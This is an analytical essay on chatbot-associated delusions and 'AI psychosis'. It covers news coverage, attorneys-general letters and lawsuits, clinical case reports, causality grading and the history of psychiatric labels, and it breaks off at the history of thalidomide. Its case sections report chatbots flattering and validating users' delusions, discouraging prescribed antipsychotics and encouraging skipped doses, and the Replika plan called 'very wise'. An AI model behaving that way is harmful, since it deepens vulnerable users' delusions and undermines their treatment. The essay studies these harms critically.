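Three themes recurred. Some people believed they had uncovered a hidden truth about reality, some believed the chatbot was sentient or divine, and some had formed a romantic attachment to it. Morrin and colleagues concluded that chatbots might validate or amplify delusional or grandiose ideas, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis.

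They also noticed that the people in the stories had clear delusions but apparently no hallucinations or disordered thinking, which would be unusual in schizophrenia. This is an interesting lead, but news stories are a poor place to test it. Reporters don't examine anyone's mental state, and relatives may not know if the person heard voices, whereas an elaborate belief is what makes the case a story. The same caution applies to sycophancy, since a transcript full of flattery makes a more interesting story than a dull one.

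Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues also started from media reports in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"*. The two reviews may therefore include some of the same patients, and databases built from news have the same weakness.

### Officials act on the news

On 25 August 2025, less than two weeks after Reuters published an investigation of Meta's chatbot policies, 44 American state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about the safety of children. Their letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025), refers to the investigation.

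A second letter, from state attorneys general (2025) to 13 companies on 9 December, dealt directly with "sycophantic and delusional outputs". It had 42 signatories, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter lists nine harms or groups of harms, and its footnotes make it possible to see what each one rests on:

| Evidence cited | Harms |
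|---|---|
| News stories, in one instance with a psychology blog | Four of the five incidents involving deaths; domestic violence; hospitalizations for psychosis; other delusional spirals |
| A court order | Sewell Setzer's suicide |
| A medical case report | Poisoning |

The May 2025 court order in Garcia's suit proves no more than her complaint did, though it looks like the most authoritative of these sources, because the judge was assuming that the facts she alleged were true. Some of the other references are wrong. The footnotes cite the poisoning report for three messages in which a chatbot reassured a user that something was real or that the user was sane. The intended source was presumably the Times story about Brooks, which is cited two notes later.

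Besides drawing on press reports, the attorneys general wrote that many of their offices had received similar complaints about children, though they gave no figures. They asked for safeguards rather than damages, which is reasonable when the evidence is incomplete. Some of their demands would also produce better evidence. They wanted companies to log incidents publicly, publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and notify users exposed to harmful output. They asked for commitments by 16 January 2026.

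The US Federal Trade Commission needed even less evidence to open an inquiry. In September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued, the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion-like chatbots on children and teenagers. They included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, but not Luka, the maker of Replika. The FTC used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and its announcement cites no cases of harm.

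The questions cover the companies' own monitoring, which news stories lack. But the inquiry concentrates on minors, so it may reveal little about delusions in adults. It may also be slow, since such studies often take years to be published, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. By autumn 2026 the FTC had also confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others over dangers to consumers, but declined to say more, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns* (2026).

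On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had made unfounded safety claims and that its products encouraged paranoia and delusions. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages. The suits are better read as the product of one investigation than as eight states reaching the same conclusion separately.

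### How far the news distorts

Editors and lawyers both prefer dramatic cases. Five of the eight lawsuits in the original request to group the ChatGPT cases concern a death. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that "what we're seeing in emergency departments and outpatient clinics seems very different" from the press coverage, and some clinics have seen no wave of patients like those in the press. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns lawmakers against moral panic and wants safeguards aimed at documented harms.

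This is a strong objection to using news to estimate how common the harm is or what a typical case looks like. It applies much less to a single story backed by a transcript, like Brooks's.

Critics also complain, only partly fairly, that the stories leave out psychiatric history. The Times addressed the question for Brooks, and Law360's headline *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* includes the plaintiff's diagnosis. Plaintiffs have a practical reason to disclose a diagnosis, because the defence will probably find it in discovery. Undiagnosed illness is a harder problem, because reporters won't uncover it by asking.

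Defenders of the coverage reply that nothing else was fast enough to prompt research, and the timing mostly supports them. Morrin's team had a collection of cases to analyse within a few months of the Rolling Stone story, far sooner than clinicians could have assembled one from their own patients. The coverage also reached people in the middle of a delusion, such as James from the support group. But it makes later increases in reports harder to interpret, because publicity can raise the number of reports without any rise in harm, an effect called stimulated reporting.

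But others had heard of such cases before the press did. In March 2025, nearly two months before the Rolling Stone story, a woman complained to the FTC that ChatGPT had told her son, who was having a "delusional breakdown", to stop taking his medication and not to listen to his parents. Morrin had seen patients of his own before turning to the newspapers, and OpenAI had the conversations on its servers. The journalists contributed by putting separate cases side by side in public, where a psychiatrist or a relative could recognise the pattern.

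## Case reports by clinicians

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry at Aarhus University in Denmark, described chatbot delusions before anyone had verified a case. After trying ChatGPT, he had a gut feeling that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, and he published an editorial about it in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023. According to *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025), he argued that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, could push vulnerable people into psychosis, especially if the machine confirmed far-fetched ideas. He had no patients to describe, so he made up examples, including one user who believed a foreign intelligence agency was spying on them through the chatbot and another who believed they had worked out a plan with ChatGPT to save the planet.

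Østergaard conceded in *Chatbots and delusions* that this was speculation at the time. It deserves some credit as a prediction, because he published it almost two years before the press took up the subject. The Danish student who offered his help to politicians in 2025 is a lot like the second invented patient. But delusions often incorporate new technology, so somebody was fairly likely to have one about chatbots eventually. His prediction that the chatbot's replies would help build the belief was bolder. Checking it requires a clinician who has examined the patient and, ideally, read the chat log.

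Few people read the editorial at first. Its monthly views rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, as press coverage grew and users, relatives and journalists wrote to Østergaard about similar episodes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) then called for case reports by mental health professionals, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it.

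Østergaard also opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be manic. ChatGPT matched his excitement, drafted a flirtatious message to a waitress for a man who had just been out to dinner with his family, and wrote a pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. Østergaard acknowledged that this was a single conversation and that he may have steered the chatbot. The test shows how ChatGPT would reply to someone who sounded manic, but not how those replies would affect someone who was.

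### What a clinician can add

Clinicians can interview a patient and read the transcript, as a reporter can, but they can also examine the patient's mental state, order blood and urine tests, consider other diagnoses, and see what happens after treatment.

*Machine Madness* (2025), by Caldwell and Ho, describes a 41-year-old man who called the police from a hotel because he believed that unseen forces were targeting him over his work with AI. He had a history of drug-induced psychosis, and laboratory tests supported his father's account that he was using cannabis and anabolic steroids. Without those details, the case would sound like a typical chatbot delusion. The report also shows how thin a case report can be. The man left the emergency department the next day, so there was no follow-up, and Caldwell and Ho quote nothing from his exchanges with AI. They think AI use probably made him worse,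 mainly because he was working such long hours with it that he barely slept.

An earlier report, published on 5 August 2025, described a 60-year-old man who developed psychosis after asking ChatGPT for diet advice. He took sodium bromide for three months and began to have paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, when the normal maximum is about 7, and his symptoms faded after he stopped taking it and received treatment, so his doctors could be confident that bromide was the cause. But they never saw the conversation, as PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT’s health advice* points out, and couldn't confirm what ChatGPT had told him. In cases of delusions, by contrast, the conversation often survives, but no blood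 test can measure its effect.

### A woman looking for her brother

Psychiatrists most often cite the case reported by Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González calls their report probably the first clinical account of AI-associated psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal.

The patient, "Ms. A", was a 26-year-old medical professional. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had a history of depression and anxiety but not of psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models and understood how they work, though she had never used a chatbot. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

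She started using GPT-4o after a spell on call that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She asked it some mundane questions, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night she gave ChatGPT more details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It told her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness wasn't possible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

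Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared completely on the third, cariprazine, which she took along with a sedative for sleep, and she went home after seven days. The diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

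Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and had long conversations with it about a relationship. Her account had meanwhile moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling by air, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered on cariprazine and left hospital after three days.

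### Grading the cause

Specialists in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they are on sale, have a routine for judging whether a drug caused one patient's illness. They ask whether the illness began at a plausible time after the patient took the drug, and whether anything else could explain it. They also ask whether the illness eased when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and returned when the patient took it again (rechallenge). Doctors can rarely justify a deliberate rechallenge, since it risks repeating the harm, but patients sometimes go back to a drug on their own.

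The WHO-UMC scale, which UMC developed with national drug monitoring centres, combines the answers into a grade:

| Grade | Timing | Other causes | After stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible recovery; satisfactory rechallenge if needed |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Reasonable recovery |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information missing or unclear |
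| Unlikely | Improbable | Offer a plausible explanation | Not a criterion |

Two other labels cover reports with too little information to grade. A grade of "certain" also requires the event to be a specific, objective disorder or a recognised drug reaction, such as a severe allergic reaction immediately after a repeat dose. Delusions have many causes, and nothing in a patient's symptoms would identify a chatbot as the source, so no chatbot delusion could be graded "certain", even with a perfect rechallenge.

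The timing of Ms. A's belief seems to support the theory that the chatbot contributed. Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the belief arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use and that "there was no precursor". But she had already lost a lot of sleep before she first opened ChatGPT, and she was the one who raised the question of an AI version of her brother. Perhaps she was already becoming ill and the long conversation was an early symptom. Similarly, Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, and nobody thinks the showers cause the mania.

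The case can't be rated "probable" because there are other possible causes. Pierre and colleagues list her mood disorder, the stimulant, lack of sleep and what she described as a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. The dechallenge is weak evidence too, because when she got better in hospital she was also off the stimulant, on an antipsychotic and taking something to help her sleep.

The relapse is hard to interpret as a rechallenge with ChatGPT because several other things had changed. She had gone back to ChatGPT and was using it heavily, but she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and lost sleep while travelling. The stimulant fits the same pattern as the chatbot, since she recovered after stopping it and relapsed after restarting it. The model was different too, because she was now using GPT-5. Pierre and colleagues say that the second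 set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they take as some support for the idea that its role was coincidental.

The case is best graded "possible". The timing of the first episode isn't improbable, and the log shows ChatGPT reinforcing the particular belief she had when she reached the hospital. "Unlikely" is also arguable, since lost sleep preceded both episodes and could explain them without a chatbot. Pierre and colleagues conclude from the log that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. That claim is stronger than "possible" but also narrower. The log is good evidence that ChatGPT helped shape what she believed about her brother, but it can't establish whether she would have become psychotic that week anyway, perhaps with some other belief.

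Another assessor might choose a different grade. In *Causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, three health professionals independently used the scale on 90 suspected reactions at a Brazilian hospital, and their agreement was only slight. The scale also assumes that the patient receives the exposure, like a 40 mg dose, whereas Ms. A partly created hers by asking for magical realism.

### Later cases

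Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties in London with no psychiatric history. He had taken a large amount of psilocybin mushrooms, with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. During that week he talked at length with GPT-4o about what he took to be a spiritual awakening. Shah and Morrin had the whole transcript of one discussion and print enough of it for readers to judge the tone. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, GPT-4o told him that he "might be a prototype for what's next". It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan.

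Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause, so the chatbot rates at best a weak "possible" as a cause of the mania itself. The evidence that ChatGPT interfered with his treatment is much stronger. When he asked about mania, it answered that "mania usually comes with a loss of insight", and presented his asking for care as a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. Refusing a prescription is a specific decision at a known time, so it is easier to trace to a message than an illness that developed over a week is.

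Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe similar interference. A 19-year-old man already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, so the chatbot can't have caused it. After six weeks of medication he had barely improved, and it emerged that Noah had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, and his delusions weakened over about three months. He was also using the chatbot less by then, so it is hard to say how much each change helped. The paper quotes no chat log and calls the case a "vignette", which makes it weaker evidence than the London case. Still, the mother who complained to the FTC in March 2025 had described the same kind of advice.

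*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a case that shows why follow-up matters. A 13-year-old girl arrived at a British emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and fluctuating confusion. She had a mild fever and a racing heart, and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. Doctors found no underlying physical disease, though she probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Her mania cleared within three weeks. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which fits her family history of mood disorders. A news story written during the first week would have lacked the evidence of a recurring illness. The chatbot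 may still have helped to set off the first episode, particularly as she recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it.

The Danish student's case is the hardest of these to explain without the chatbot. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, and his psychiatrists, who published the case in August 2026, found no drug use or physical illness. That leaves mainly stress, a much weaker alternative explanation than a large dose of psilocybin.

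Even so, his symptoms eased on the ward while he was still using ChatGPT, and he never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. This counts only slightly against the idea that the chatbot was keeping him ill, because he later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get discharged. Three weeks later the delusions were gone, but his psychiatrists don't say when he stopped using ChatGPT, so I can't tell whether this was a dechallenge. I would grade this case "possible" too, though with more confidence than Ms. A's. His psychiatrists' agreement with him about the cause adds less than the facts they report, because one of them, Østergaard, was already "quite certain" of the link in 2025.

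### What a run of cases can settle

Clinicians in California, London and Denmark each found the harm in a patient's own log. Together, their reports establish that it happens and are more than enough to count as a signal.

The reports also give a better picture than the press coverage did. Morrin's review of news stories had found delusions without hallucinations. The London man and the 19-year-old fit that description, but the 13-year-old doesn't. Mania stands out more. Of the six patients whose delusions involved AI, three were diagnosed with mania or bipolar disorder, and Ms. A's doctors considered such a diagnosis. Østergaard had suggested in 2025 that some of the press cases were really mania, and that chatbots might worsen it by feeding a user's elation. "AI psychosis" may therefore be a misleading name for many of these episodes.

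Case reports can't show how often these harms occur, however many are published. Journals prefer to publish new kinds of cases, and several of these reports are presented as the first, or among the first, of their kind. Once dozens of reports have described ChatGPT calling a man a genius, another will be hard to publish, so the number of reports could level off while the number of patients keeps rising.

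More reports won't show what would have happened without the chatbot either. At least four of the six patients had slept very little before they came to hospital. If the next hundred have too, sleep loss will remain just as good an explanation. To separate the effects of sleep loss from those of the chatbot, researchers need to compare such patients with people who slept just as badly but didn't spend the night talking to a chatbot. In October 2026, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues) still described the existing evidence as mainly case reports, viewpoints and simulated experiments.

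## What earlier psychiatric cases teach about naming

Psychiatrists have often had to decide whether a run of similar cases was a new illness. Laboratory tests can rarely settle this, because most psychiatric diagnoses are agreed descriptions of symptoms. A name helps doctors recognise the next case, but it may also imply a theory about the cause, and doctors can repeat that theory for decades before anyone checks it.

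### Folie à deux

In 1877 two French psychiatrists, Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret, described *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), in which one person takes on another's delusion. According to *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, their description set several conditions. The first person, the primary, was mentally ill and the more intelligent and dominant of the two. The second, the secondary, had been healthy. The two lived closely together, cut off from other people, and the delusion was about something that could conceivably happen. After they separated, the secondary soon recovered.

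The name therefore implied that a sick person could pass a delusion to a healthy one. By 1942 the English-language literature contained 103 cases. The idea later entered the two main diagnostic manuals, as "shared psychotic disorder" in the American DSM and "induced delusional disorder" in the World Health Organization's ICD.

Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed cases published between 1993 and 2005. They found 64 and analysed the 42 that met their criteria. Twelve of the 42 secondaries (the people who took on the primary patient's delusion) had another diagnosis, which was schizophrenia in six cases. An earlier review, covering 1942 to 1993, had found other diagnoses in 89% of secondaries. Doctors treated only eight of the 42 by separation alone. Arnone and colleagues suggest that contact with the primary may only have triggered an illness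 that the secondary would have developed anyway.

Published cases can't settle that, since doctors tend to write up the unusual ones, and 30 of the 42 secondaries had no other diagnosis. Some healthy people may well have caught a delusion from a relative. The mistake was to define the secondary as healthy, which discouraged doctors from looking for illness in that person. The idea of folie à deux was more than 130 years old when DSM-5 was published in 2013. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) points out that neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 lists it as a separate diagnosis.

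### Machines in delusions

In *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (1919), the psychoanalyst Tausk built a theory mainly on one patient. "Natalija A.", a 31-year-old former philosophy student in Vienna, believed that an electrical machine made in Berlin had been controlling her for six and a half years. She believed that it had the shape of her body, that she felt the blow when somebody struck it, and that its operator was a professor whose courtship she had refused. By her third visit, she believed that Tausk was under its influence too.

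Tausk argued that the machine comes late in the illness, after patients notice thoughts and sensations that feel alien and look for a cause. Many had the same complaints but blamed telepathy, or nobody, instead of a machine. Natalija A. said that the professor had turned to the machine only after trying to influence her by suggestion. Tausk also claimed that the machine represented the patient's own body, especially the genitals, but this claim rests on dream interpretation and is much harder to test. The term "influencing machine" survived as a description of a symptom but never became a diagnosis.

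If Tausk was right about the order of events, technology can supply the content of a delusion without causing it. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that the content follows the technology. In the records of 120 Slovenian patients from 1881 to 2000, delusions of influence and control became more common after people acquired radio and television. Of 201 patients with delusions in an American outpatient programme, 104 had delusions about technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year between 2016 and 2024.

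These figures describe what patients' delusions were about, and they could look the same if technology had caused no extra psychosis. Some patients have had delusions about the internet without ever having used it or a computer. Internet use can't have made them ill, and they must have picked up the idea from the culture around them.

In 2005 the psychologist Vaughan Bell and colleagues described four patients with delusions about the internet. Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005) describes one, a woman who had become suspicious of an ingredient on a chewing gum packet and used a search engine to investigate. Psychiatrists had traditionally focused on how a delusion had formed and how firmly the patient held it, and had treated its subject as irrelevant. Bell and colleagues used the four cases to argue that an internet theme could matter to diagnosis and treatment. No diagnosis of "internet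 delusion" followed, and later writers have mostly seen such cases as familiar delusions with a new subject. But the chewing gum case doesn't quite fit the pattern of Natalija A.'s machine, because a search engine returns real results when a worried person types in a question.

The internet also raised a problem with the definition of delusion. *'Mind Control' Experiences on the Internet* (Bell, Maiden and colleagues, 2006) examined online accounts by people who believed that others were controlling their minds. The accounts were very likely delusional, and their writers had formed a community around them. Under ICD-11, a belief is not a delusion if it is normal in the person's culture. If an online group counts as a culture, its members' beliefs may no longer qualify as delusions.

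### Gaming disorder and excited delirium

Gaming disorder grew out of a broader idea, internet addiction. In 1996 the American psychologist Kimberly Young published the case of a 43-year-old homemaker whose internet use had damaged her family life, although she had no history of addiction or mental illness. Twelve years later, Swaminath (2008) still asked in *Internet addiction disorder* whether the condition was "fact or fad". He described a British survey that used the term "discomgoogolation" for distress at being offline and reported that 76% of Britons could not live without the internet. A category that might cover three quarters of the country is too broad to be of much use to a doctor.

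DSM-5 was more cautious. It included only gaming, and put "internet gaming disorder" in a section for conditions that needed further study. It proposed nine criteria, of which a person had to meet at least five within a year. Researchers could use the same rule to count cases while they argued about whether the condition was a disorder. The WHO made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in ICD-11, over objections from researchers who feared that it would stigmatise healthy players. That argument continues, but both sides can see which people the definition covers.

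"Excited delirium" had a much worse history. In 1985 Charles Wetli, a medical examiner in Miami, and the psychiatrist David Fishbain described seven cocaine users who became wildly agitated and died suddenly, five of them in police custody. Police forces and medical examiners began using the label to explain deaths during arrests. In 2009 a task force of the American College of Emergency Physicians called it a real syndrome, although neither the DSM nor the ICD ever listed it.

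Restraint was the obvious confounder. A man who dies while several officers hold him down may have died from the restraint, but a death certificate that lists "excited delirium" attributes his death to a medical condition. Wetli had also attributed the deaths of more than a dozen Black women in Miami to cocaine combined with sex. When the chief medical examiner re-examined the cases, he concluded that the women had been murdered. The college withdrew its approval of the 2009 paper in October 2023, 38 years after the first seven cases.

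A label for chatbot delusions could stop an investigation early in much the same way. A doctor who writes "AI psychosis" in a patient's notes may not look hard for bipolar disorder or drug use. A company could make the opposite mistake by attributing a case to "pre-existing illness" without reading the chat log.

### A machine that answers back

*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) treats chatbot delusions as a familiar illness in a new medium, but makes an exception for interactivity, because books and films don't converse. John Torous, the Boston psychiatrist, made the same distinction in the Harvard Gazette interview. He can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, but he can't say that about a chatbot.

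A man who finds hidden messages in a radio broadcast has to work out their meaning for himself. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot doing this for someone. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, had asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT supplied several of the details, claiming to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

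Augustin and colleagues propose that delusions may be shifting from ones *about* technology to ones that people build *through* it. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one. The receipt shows that a chatbot, unlike a radio, can add to a delusion on request, but not that chatbots make more people psychotic than radios did.

Some researchers call the process a "technological folie à deux", borrowing a psychiatric term from 1877. Dohnány et al. describe feedback loops in which a chatbot's habits and a user's biases strengthen each other. Nielsen and Osler object that folie à deux needs a primary who is ill, and a chatbot isn't ill. The roles also fit poorly because in many reported cases the user raised the strange idea first and the chatbot went along with it, so the chatbot behaved more like the secondary.

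The comparison does help answer one question, whether a delusion can spread through text and voice alone. *Shared psychotic disorder in the digital age*, a case series from 2025, describes three young men in different cities in West Bengal who came to share a persecutory delusion over three years of daily contact in an online gaming guild. They never lived together. This is only three cases, and the men were humans who could believe what they told each other. Still, physical closeness seems to matter less than Lasègue and Falret thought.

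### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Nielsen and Osler base their main objection to the term "AI psychosis" on the distinction between the form of an experience and its content. A person can remember a white mouse, imagine one or hallucinate one. The content is the same but the form differs, and a doctor would worry only about the hallucination. Similarly, the belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. If "AI psychosis" means any psychosis that involves AI, it groups patients by content and may hide the differences that matter most to their care.

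"AI-induced psychosis" names a process, but it also asserts a cause. Nielsen and Osler compare it to talking about "job loss psychosis". Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, use the term anyway and say that they don't mean "induced" causally, which is a lot to ask of readers. They also admit that it may cover four different things:

- a psychotic illness in which AI is only the subject of the delusions
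- psychosis that AI-related stress sets off in a vulnerable person
- strong, odd beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced but that fall short of psychosis
- mania or depression with psychotic beliefs about AI

They say existing reports aren't enough to reliably tell these apart. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, use the popular name, but only as a description. The name spread faster than the data. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

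Clinics could miss a rise in psychosis caused by chatbots, which weakens one argument against the term "AI-induced". Nielsen and Osler suggest that if chatbots could cause psychosis in healthy people, clinics should be seeing far more cases, given how many people now use chatbots. But if 160,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would develop psychosis in a year anyway, and chatbots added another 5%, the 8,000 extra patients would be scattered across the world and hardly any clinic would notice the increase.

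### Four roles for a chatbot

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and Torous proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health* that clinicians ask which of four roles the chatbot played, rather than argue over one name. The amplifier and object examples below are hypotheticals Torous gave the Harvard Gazette.

| Role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Chatbot use sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it | The Danish student, if his psychiatrists are right about the cause |
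| Amplifier | Chatbot use worsens an existing illness | A patient whose illness was under control stays up every night with a chatbot "partner", sleeps less and withdraws from people |
| Co-author | The chatbot helps develop a story that leads to risky action | A 19-year-old broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill the Queen, after his Replika companion had called his plan "very wise" |
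| Object | The delusion is about the chatbot | A person who is developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers |

The roles matter in practice because taking away the chatbot might help the patient who stays up all night, but it probably wouldn't stop the schizophrenia in the last example.

The four terms describe different aspects of a case, not four kinds of patient, so one person can fit several. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" are about cause and depend on the patient's history. "Object" is about content, and "co-author" is about what happened in the conversation. For Ms. A, ChatGPT was a co-author and possibly also a catalyst. A clinician should therefore record each role separately and say how sure they are of it.

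Torous thinks catalyst cases are very rare, because patients aren't arriving at hospitals and saying that AI made them ill. This is weak evidence, since someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a secret mission won't describe it as the cause of an illness, and doctors may not ask about chatbot use.

### For and against a separate diagnosis

In August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues set out the arguments for and against a recognised diagnosis without taking a side. The arguments in favour are that a diagnosis would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, as Au Yeung and colleagues think the gaming entries did for games, and would give researchers common criteria. It could also lead to specific treatment, such as limits on chatbot use or therapy sessions in which patients test what the chatbot told them. Doctors and insurers might take patients more seriously, and companies would find the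 problem harder to ignore.

They also argue that the cases look different from established psychotic illness. Natalija A. felt a machine was controlling her against her will, whereas some chatbot users willingly hand over their decisions. People with schizophrenia often lose interest in company, but these users seem to redirect their interest toward the chatbot. But the comparison relies largely on press stories and single case reports.

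One argument against a new diagnosis is that psychiatrists can already describe such patients. They routinely note stresses that may have set off an episode, and heavy chatbot use could be one of them. ICD-11 also has a diagnosis for psychosis that comes on suddenly and passes quickly. A new diagnosis could imply a cause that nobody has established and add to stigma. It could also draw attention away from other harms, such as when a chatbot confirms an anorexic user's view of their body or gives endless reassurance to someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

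The case against a new diagnosis seems stronger for now, because most of the benefits don't require one. A hospital can add a question about chatbots to its standard assessment, and researchers can agree on a working definition, while the patient's formal diagnosis remains bipolar disorder or something else. Pressure on companies is the exception. Nielsen and Osler object to the term "AI psychosis", but concede that such a striking phrase may be one of the few tools for holding companies to account where regulation is weak. That is a good reason for campaigners to use it, but not for doctors to put it in a patient's notes.

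### When the label changes the cases

Unlike bacteria, people can learn about a diagnosis and change in response to it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. People who hear of a category may start to understand and describe their own experience in its terms. Doctors then see patients who match the category more closely, or in new ways, and revise the category to fit.

Au Yeung and colleagues think that heavy media coverage could strengthen the loop, and that some people may come across the label while talking to a chatbot. Looping can also make people avoid a label. Nielsen and Osler worry that users who are attached to a chatbot will hide the attachment from family and doctors for fear of being called psychotic.

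None of this means the suffering is invented. James, from the support group, was already deluded when he read about Brooks. But looping makes similarities between cases weaker evidence. If a patient in 2026 describes a "spiral" that began with harmless questions and ended in a secret mission, they may have learned the outline from the news. Accounts recorded before the label became popular in May 2025, such as the FTC complaint that March, are more independent of each other, as are chat logs from users who hadn't yet heard of the problem.

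This is one argument for waiting before naming a condition. Another is that a bad name is hard to get rid of, as the histories of folie à deux and excited delirium show. But waiting also makes cases harder to find, since nobody can search hospital records for something that doctors didn't think to write down. Each year without an agreed term, doctors overlook chatbot use in more patients, as they at first did with the Danish student.

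It is better to name a harm early, with written criteria, but keep the name provisional and free of any claim about cause, roughly as DSM-5 did with gaming. "AI-associated delusions" comes closer than "AI-induced psychosis", but it still needs an agreed definition. Augustin and colleagues apply it only to beliefs that the user and the chatbot built up together, which would exclude someone who merely fears that ChatGPT is spying on them, though a broader definition could include that person. The term also leaves out mania without delusions, so counting only delusions will probably miss some of the people whom chatbots may be harming.

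## How drug safety turns reports into warnings

For about sixty years, drug regulators have collected reports of suspected harm without waiting for an agreed diagnosis, and looked for the ones worth pursuing. They began because of a sedative called thalidomide.

### Thalidomide and the Yellow Card

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 under the name Contergan, and British sales began in April 1958. According to The Conversation's *Remind me again, what is thalidomide*, the drug became West Germany's top sedative, and doctors and pregnant women there seem to have started using it for nausea in the first half of 1959. *The History of Thalidomide* points out that nobody had given thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale.

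Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, spent several months of 1961 talking to families whose babies had missing or shortened limbs, without finding an obvious cause. On 11 November, according to Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide*, a mother mentioned that she had taken Contergan. In Lenz's first questionnaires about a fifth of the mothers reported taking the drug, but when he asked about it by name, half did. A history from Sydney University Press gives the figure he presented in November as 41 of 46. Asking about one drug by name can also produce false memories, so it helped that Lenz compared the rate of the defect among users with the rate expected in the general population.

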